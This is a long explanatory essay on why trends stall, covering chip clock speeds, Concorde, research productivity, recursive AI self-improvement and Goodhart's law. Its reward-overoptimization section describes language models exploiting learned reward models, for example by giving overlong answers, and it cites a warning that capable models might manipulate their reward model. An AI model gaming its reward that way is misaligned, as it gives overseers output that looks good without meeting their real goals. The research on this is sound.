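Dennard and colleagues identified the cause thirty years early, writing in 1974 that leakage would not scale with the rest of the transistor. They were mainly worried about memory chips and did not say when leakage would cause trouble. According to the forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi returned to the problem in 1995, in guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. The commenter argues that people in the industry knew about the limit long before it became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way round it. Shekhar Borkar gave the clearest early warning about clock speed in 1999, five years before Intel cancelled Tejas. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* summarises his warning as saying that rising frequencies were pushing power density past manageable limits.

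Forecasters who worked from clock speed did worse. Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* reproduces a comparison of real machines with the clock speeds projected in the semiconductor industry's regular roadmap. The editions up to 2004 matched the fastest processors reasonably well. The 2006 edition projected 20 GHz by 2012, with growth of almost 18 per cent a year, although clock speeds had been stuck at around 3 GHz since 2004. It was right about how fast transistors could switch but left out the power limits on a whole chip. Later editions cut the projected growth rate to about 8 per cent, and then to 4.3 per cent in 2012.

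### Concorde

Concorde, the airliner built by Britain and France, met its speed target. It cruised at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, and flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. The other airlines that had taken options to buy Concorde never bought any.

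The two main side costs of Concorde's speed both came from the shock waves that any aircraft produces when it flies faster than sound. Producing them takes energy, so the aircraft burns more fuel. Concorde could carry about 95 tonnes of fuel for 100 passengers and used most of it to cross the Atlantic. That was nearly a tonne per seat, several times as much as a Boeing 747 needed. Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) gives a return fare of $7,000, or nearly double that in today's money, even with heavy subsidies from the British and French governments.

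The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Air Force tried to show that booms were harmless by repeatedly flying jets over Oklahoma City. The booms broke windows and turned the public against supersonic flight. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, three years before Concorde entered service. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure to booms. Concorde could not use its speed between American cities, which left it mainly with ocean routes. Airlines therefore needed fewer aircraft, so each one had to carry a larger share of development and maintenance costs.

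Speed also has diminishing returns. On a 5,500-kilometre route, going from 900 to 1,800 kilometres an hour saves about three hours, but doubling the speed again saves only about another hour and a half. Anyone could have calculated this in 1960, but the calculation doesn't show whether saving three hours is worth nearly a tonne of fuel. In the 1960s, aircraft manufacturers generally assumed that most long-haul flights would become supersonic.

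### Supersonic flight in 2026

On 2 July 2026 the FAA published a proposal to replace the overland speed ban with a noise limit. Operators could fly faster than sound over the United States if any boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom peaked at 1.94 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit.

Operators could meet the limit by using Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so if an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves bend upwards before they reach the surface. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this with its XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025, but the technique depends on the weather and gives up most of Concorde's speed advantage over ordinary airliners. *FAA Wants To Legalize Supersonic Flight If Sonic Booms Stay Quiet Enough* (Werner,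 2026) gives the XB-1's speed as Mach 1.12, about a third faster than an ordinary airliner. That would save about an hour on a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States. NASA is testing another approach with its X-59, an aircraft shaped to make a quieter boom, but the proposal would prohibit any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, even a quiet one.

The rule would not by itself bring supersonic airliners back. The FAA took comments until 17 August and still has to set noise standards for take-off and landing. It does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of a new design because of this rule alone. President Trump's 2025 executive order on supersonic flight calls for final noise standards by June 2027. As of July, the Senate had still not acted on a bill that would require the FAA to allow flights whose booms do not reach the ground, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed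 FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

The rule also does not address fuel, and the FAA could not estimate what it would cost operators to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground. The only savings the FAA quantified are about $2.4 million in processing flight authorisations. Reason reports that Boom Supersonic has 130 orders and preorders, and that its chief executive spoke in 2021 of aiming for $100 tickets. The order count is weak evidence that the aircraft will be profitable, since airlines also took options on Concorde.

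### Physics, economics and false alarms

Physics and economics both helped to end the rise in clock speeds and the use of Concorde. Physics determined how quickly heat, fuel use and noise grew with speed, while customers and governments decided how much of each they would accept. Chip makers could have sold faster processors with expensive cooling if enough customers had wanted them. DeBenedictis (2007) reports that Tom Theis of IBM said clock speeds had overshot a natural level of about 2 GHz because the industry had slightly misjudged how the market weighed speed against power. Concorde's sonic boom was a physical effect of its speed, and the ban on supersonic flight over land was a political response to it.

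In both cases the side cost gave a better warning than the trend in speed. Borkar identified power density as a problem while clock speeds were still rising, and twelve years before Concorde carried a paying passenger, the Oklahoma City tests showed how sonic booms would affect public opinion. But a side cost can also give a false alarm. In the early 1980s chips were already hot enough to worry their designers, and one Hewlett-Packard processor used more than 7 watts, a lot at the time. Designers then switched to a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when it changes state, and the National Research Council estimates that this cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold. Anyone who had extended the power trend in 1983 would have predicted the end of faster clocks about twenty years too early.

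## Research effort: progress that continues while each step costs more

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled, but each further doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more research. A metric can keep improving like this for decades without slowing, because people keep increasing the effort behind it. Forecasting when the progress will end requires knowing how quickly the work is getting harder and where the extra effort comes from.

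### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a metric divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 per cent a year, and forty years later the same growth takes 400 researchers, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level, even though yields have grown steadily throughout. To include equipment and laboratories as well as people, the paper calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

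The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, that doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Transistor density had kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity had halved about every ten years.

Farm yields follow a similar pattern. American corn and soybean yields have risen fairly steadily since the 1960s, but research on improving the seed grew more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. The increase was smaller, though still several-fold, if research on protecting crops is included. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved through falling cancer deaths with the number of clinical trials. The ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just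 over one by 2006. Yet the productivity of cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, much as Turgot expected a second and third tilling to do more than the first.

Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. In this case, effort did not grow enough to offset the fall in productivity, and growth fell by almost half.

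### Disputes over the measure

The figure for the whole economy is the easiest to dispute. It uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital, and many things besides new ideas affect it. Researchers might also be as productive as before but spread over more products, so that each product improves more slowly. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and diseases partly to address this second objection, since spreading researchers over more products cannot explain a decline in research productivity within a single product.

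Matching the research to the metric is harder. Chip makers also researched lower power use and better circuit design, which transistor density does not measure. The economists tried wider and narrower counts of semiconductor research and found a decline with each, so the direction is fairly secure, but it would be a mistake to treat the factor of 18 as precise.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* instead questions the use of proportional growth as the benchmark. By that measure, doubling a chip from a billion transistors to two billion counts the same as doubling it from a thousand to two thousand. If the metric is the number of transistors added to a chip each year, output per researcher rose well over 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues chose proportional growth because many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain it forever, and they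 wanted to test that assumption. Their result contradicts it, but doesn't mean that a chip researcher now achieves less in absolute terms.

### Eroom's law

Drug companies were less successful than chip makers at offsetting the rising cost of research. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) counted the new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The count halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, falling roughly 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Spending grew enormously, but the number of drugs approved each year stayed roughly flat.

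They proposed four main causes. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of them now cheap generics. Regulators have also become more cautious, usually after a drug has harmed people, and they seldom relax a rule. Companies tended to spend too freely on research, since the first to market could earn so much. Finally, the industry put too much faith in basic research and brute-force screening. It tested huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, although hitting the target often did little for the patient.

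These causes lead to different forecasts. Good drugs accumulate, so the first problem should get worse with every success. But a legislature could change how cautious regulators are, and a company can stop overspending or go back to a better method. The fall in approvals per dollar looks the same whichever cause is responsible, so no one in 2010 could have known from the trend alone whether it would continue.

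*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that drug approvals per billion dollars of research spending stopped falling and began to rise after about 2010. The paper attributes much of the change to better information, such as genetic evidence that a target matters in human disease, which helps companies choose projects and abandon weak ones early. Companies also turned towards rare diseases, where trials can be smaller. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Approvals have since run at around 50 in most years while spending has kept growing, so the improvement in the ratio has probably stalled. Counting approvals also gives a drug for a few hundred patients the same weight as one for millions.

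### Forecasting the supply of effort

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Moore's law calculation, had earlier put the relationship into a formula. Let A be the level of a technology and E the research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up when research effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the work gets harder as the technology advances.

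With constant effort, growth slows as A rises. If effort grows at a steady rate n, however, A can grow at a steady rate g, provided the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

λn = βg, which gives g = (λ/β) n.

Transistor density on chips grew about 35 per cent a year (g) and research effort about 6.7 per cent (n), both continuously compounded, so λ/β was about 5. This means each 1 per cent of growth in research effort supported about 5 per cent of growth in transistor density.

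If chip makers had frozen their research effort at some point in this period, density would still have risen by about 91 per cent in the next two years, instead of doubling, assuming λ equals 1. The growth rate would have taken about fifteen years to halve. An observer would have noticed little change in density at first, but would have known at once from research budgets that the trend could not last.

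A forecaster should therefore ask who can keep paying for more research, and for how long. A single industry can double its research every ten years as long as its sales are growing and it can hire people from elsewhere. A whole economy can't do this indefinitely, because researchers can't exceed 100 per cent of the workforce. Even a firm that can afford more research may stop earlier, if the extra research is no longer worth its cost.

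### When the output supplies the effort

The calculation changes if the technology itself does the research. Suppose that doubling A also doubles the available effort, so that E = A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining work is harder. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if β is larger. The table shows how long each successive doubling takes, in units of the first doubling's length.

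| λ − β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 4 | 22.6 | 75 |

In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 3.4 units of time. No real system could do that, so a bottleneck would have to stop the acceleration. In the last row, progress never stops, but each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. β can be positive in either row, so both can have diminishing returns to research. Knowing that ideas are getting harder to find therefore isn't enough to tell whether progress will speed up.

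Doubling the level of a technology usually raises research effort by less than double. If effort E depends on the technology level A as E = A^φ, progress accelerates when (λ/β) × φ is greater than 1. For chips, λ/β was about 5, so progress would have accelerated only if φ had been above 0.19, meaning that each doubling of density raised research effort by more than 14 per cent. Effort rose by about 14 per cent per doubling, just enough for steady growth. To the extent that sales of better chips paid for that research, the industry was already funding its own increases in effort.

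### The condition for AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising with A even when staff and computing power stay fixed.

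They estimate the return to research, λ/β, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs were both roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point.

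There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think the self-reported gain is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for human tasks would overstate the gain in research, which also depends on experiments and computing power.

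The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The economists also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which people reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same calculation gives only 2 to 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the threshold. But one estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort was still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent figure would exceed it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

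An acceleration could also be temporary, because AI may improve some parts of the training process quickly and others hardly at all. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half its possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the cost. This is an example of Amdahl's law, applied to a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. They also think progress may speed up in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without a similar change in the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

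Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on figures OpenAI published about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time, and their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent on tasks of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to infer research ability directly from a benchmark.

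He also cites Anthropic's self-reported chart of its research work, in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of tasks but completes none autonomously. These figures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence of how much it speeds researchers up, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a lot of time.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, gives a rare measure of what a research step costs. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version. At the human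 rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent. AI agents had so far contributed little to the contest.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published several signs that AI is speeding up its work. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared Claude's research decisions with people's, Claude did better in 50 per cent of cases with its 2025 models and 64 per cent with Mythos Preview. Both results are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor guide to research progress, just as the study of GitHub developers showed they are a poor guide to software releases.

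METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, eleven weeks of work at the company and about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

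METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of it, perhaps 80 per cent. On those figures, AI would be adding about 0.7 times the old rate of progress. AI's role is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics by April, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that change without help from AI, and METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

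Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

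Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research output had risen 12-fold, progress should have sped up by much more than 1.9 times, unless something else was holding it back. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, so I think it's more likely that much of the gap comes from staff overstating their productivity.

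The recent doubling of productivity still matters for Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, because their 9 per cent is an average since early 2025 and the effect could be stronger now. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, productivity doubles with a gain of about five points. The latest step would therefore meet the threshold if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5 and the staff are right about the doubling.

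METR's result does not show that the condition holds, because a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with other inputs fixed, and AI companies are increasing theirs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. That spending includes AI labour. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes another OpenAI chart, in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, a researcher would use $150,000 of AI over 250 working days.

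## Proxies: when the metric rises and the goal does not

In the formula for the stopping point, each extra unit of the metric is worth the same amount, v, but often this isn't true. Most metrics are proxies, numbers that stand in for a goal, and the more people optimise a proxy, the less another unit may do for the goal. Its value can fall to zero and then turn negative while the metric climbs as steadily as before. Once the value is negative, further effort does harm, even if the input is free.

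### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to Strathern (1997) and gives an example from Hanoi under French rule. Officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

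Neither wording indicates when the collapse will come. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms, which lead to quite different forecasts.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy contains noise. An employer who hires the people with the best test scores gets some who are good at the job and some who were lucky on the day. Suppose ability and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution. Someone who scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in ability. Any further gain in score is, on average, half luck and half ability, so ability keeps rising with the score. An employer who knows how much of the variation is luck can correct for it.

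The employer's correction assumes that the noise has few extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a metric depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. When very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the metric further can become useless or harmful.

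In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves a system outside the range where people observed the link between metric and goal. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal, as a teacher does by changing pupils' grades. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric to serve their own aims, as the rat catchers in Hanoi did. Nobody can tell from a graph of the metric how soon they will find a way to exploit it.

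### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors judge long-term control of diabetes by HbA1c, the percentage of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached. The goal is to prevent heart attacks, strokes, kidney disease and early death. For years the accepted rule was "the lower, the better", according to *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control*. Data from a large British study had linked any reduction in HbA1c to fewer complications, with the lowest risk below 6 per cent.

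The ACCORD trial tested whether treating patients to reach that level would protect their hearts. *Rapid kidney function decline and increased risk of heart failure* reports that researchers recruited 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk at 77 sites in the United States and Canada. They randomly assigned half to intensive treatment, with a target below 6 per cent, and half to standard treatment, with a target of 7 to 7.9 per cent.

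The metric, HbA1c, fell from an average of 8.3 per cent to 6.4 per cent under intensive treatment, compared with about 7.5 per cent under standard treatment. But *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or about 5 and 4 per cent of patients. The trial's safety board noticed the difference, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, roughly two years early.

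The ADVANCE trial had a similar design but did not find the same harm. Its researchers treated 11,140 patients in 20 countries and followed them for five years. *Haemoglobin glycation index and risk for diabetes-related complications* reports its blood-sugar results, which the table shows alongside ACCORD's.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c at the start | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Intensive target | Below 6% | 6.5% or below |
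| HbA1c reached, intensive group | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| HbA1c reached, standard group | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Deaths under intensive treatment | 257 against 203 | No excess |

Intensive treatment in ADVANCE reduced the combined rate of major complications, mainly because kidney disease fell by 20 per cent. It also raised the risk of severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) by 86 per cent. Neither trial found a reduction in cardiovascular disease, nor did a third, smaller trial of 1,791 American veterans, according to *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes*.

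The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE ended at almost the same HbA1c, so the extra deaths in ACCORD can't be a simple effect of the level reached. HbA1c fell further in ACCORD, by 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.0, and doctors there used more drugs to lower it. Many researchers suspected hypoglycaemia. But *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* notes that later analyses of ACCORD found other predictors of death, including a high HbA1c at the start and nerve damage. Severe hypoglycaemia also rose in ADVANCE without extra deaths, which is some evidence against it being the whole explanation.

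*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later analysis of ACCORD, disputes the harm. It adjusted the trial's results for patients who switched treatment and reported that intensive treatment protected against death. That conclusion depends on a model of what would have happened to those patients if they hadn't switched. The original comparison deserves more weight because it relies only on random assignment.

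ACCORD probably combines extremal and causal Goodhart. The British study followed newly diagnosed patients, whereas patients in ACCORD had typically had diabetes for about ten years. If a patient with long-standing diabetes needs several drugs to reach a low reading, that reading may not mean the same thing as it did in the British study.

### Goals that the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how optimising a metric that leaves something out can eventually make people worse off. In its example, the owners of a content recommendation website care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Each is a number, and overall utility is their sum. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The owners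 tell their ranking program to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each. The program then shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Metric | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
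| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level, while the metric rises throughout. The last step raises the metric by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result assumes that people care about every attribute, the metric includes only some of them, the attributes compete for a limited resource, and the program eventually pushes the metric as high as it can go. The theorem also has two technical conditions. The possible states that reach any given level of utility must form a bounded set, so no attribute can grow without limit while utility stays at or above that level. At least one attribute outside the metric must also be able to fall very low. They prove that under these conditions utility ends up below any chosen level.

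The proof starts with a chosen level of utility. The set of possible states at or above that level is bounded, so one of them has the highest metric. From that state, the program can still raise the metric by taking resources from something the metric leaves out, unless that thing is already at its minimum. So if the program pushes the metric to its maximum, utility falls below the chosen level.

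In the website example, variety and well-being cannot fall below zero, so utility ends at 14.14, which is disappointing but not disastrous. The unlimited loss in the theorem would require a much lower floor. The harm from optimising a real metric therefore depends partly on how bad the neglected things can get. A hospital that measures only the speed of treatment risks patients' lives, which is a worse loss than the customer goodwill a company risks by measuring only sales.

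Diminishing returns help cause the fall in utility. At the start, a small amount of attention adds seven times as much utility when the program devotes it to revenue as to variety. This advantage shrinks as revenue grows, disappears when revenue and variety are both 5, and then reverses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, this pattern is enough to bound the set of good states. If the program could always trade one attribute for another at an even rate, utility would never fall.

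Someone who could see all four numbers would know to stop at 5 and 5. The theorem doesn't show when to stop, and in practice people often stop long before they have pushed a metric to its maximum. The two researchers propose holding the neglected attributes fixed, or regularly replacing the metric with one that covers whatever people currently care about most. Both remedies require someone to keep track of what the metric leaves out.

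### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models often train them on a proxy for human approval. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. They then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far this optimisation can go before the answers get worse.

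Collecting human judgements at every step was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. Then they optimised language models against the small models' scores, which were the proxy, and checked the results with the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

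They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model's answers from where they started by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, true reward R followed

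best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each case and log is the natural logarithm. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives log d = a/b − 1 and a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which lets us convert d into a number of samples. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 and n is about 150.

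| Samples (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing unusual at 150 samples. The slope of the true reward falls steadily from the start, so a developer who tracked it would have plenty of warning. A developer who pays for each sample may want to stop well before the peak, because 147 samples cost nearly fifteen times as much as 10 and add 0.17 to the true reward.

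Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true reward began to fall. Noise in the proxy could not explain the fall, because ordinary noise slows progress without reversing it. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

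Developers can also move the peak by periodically collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times adds b d log k to the true reward under reinforcement learning. The peak then moves to k times the old distance, and the true reward there is k times as high as at the old peak. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must fail once k is large enough.

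These formulas describe models from the GPT-3 generation, and later work supports them only in part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the goal. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Two curves that agree over the measured range can have different peaks beyond it.

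The effect of more data is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of human judgements, and says researchers still hope to develop accurate scaling laws. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable enough to manipulate the reward model, a warning that matters for anyone applying the 2022 numbers to a current system.

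### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a rule that would stop optimisation before the true reward falls. They first trained agents on proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, to see how often this fall occurs. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

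The explanation is geometric. Every way the agent could behave corresponds to a point in a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction. The agent starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards increase. Eventually the agent reaches one of the sides, which mark the limits of what it can do, and moves along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

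Each time the agent meets a new wall, it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues use these diminishing returns as the signal to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. The agent should stop once its gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain it would make with no walls in the way. That threshold is 50 per cent of the unobstructed gain if θ is 30 degrees, and 17 per cent if θ is 10 degrees.

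Diminishing returns in a metric can show when to stop only if you already know roughly how good the metric is. The same fall in returns is a reason to stop if the proxy is poor and to carry on if it is good, and the proxy's curve looks identical in both cases. The researchers suggest estimating θ by having experts occasionally judge the true reward.

The rule prevented any fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops early to guard against every possible true reward within the angle θ, even though most of these would have kept improving. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule. The rule is attractive when a fall would be dangerous, but its guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ.

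### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, then hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed the problems, and other developers soon reported scores on it too. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier. Progress had slowed, which could easily have suggested that models had little room left to improve at coding.

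OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a different explanation for the slowdown. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features it didn't specify. These 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the full set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score roughly 84 per cent, so scores slowed close to a limit set by the test.

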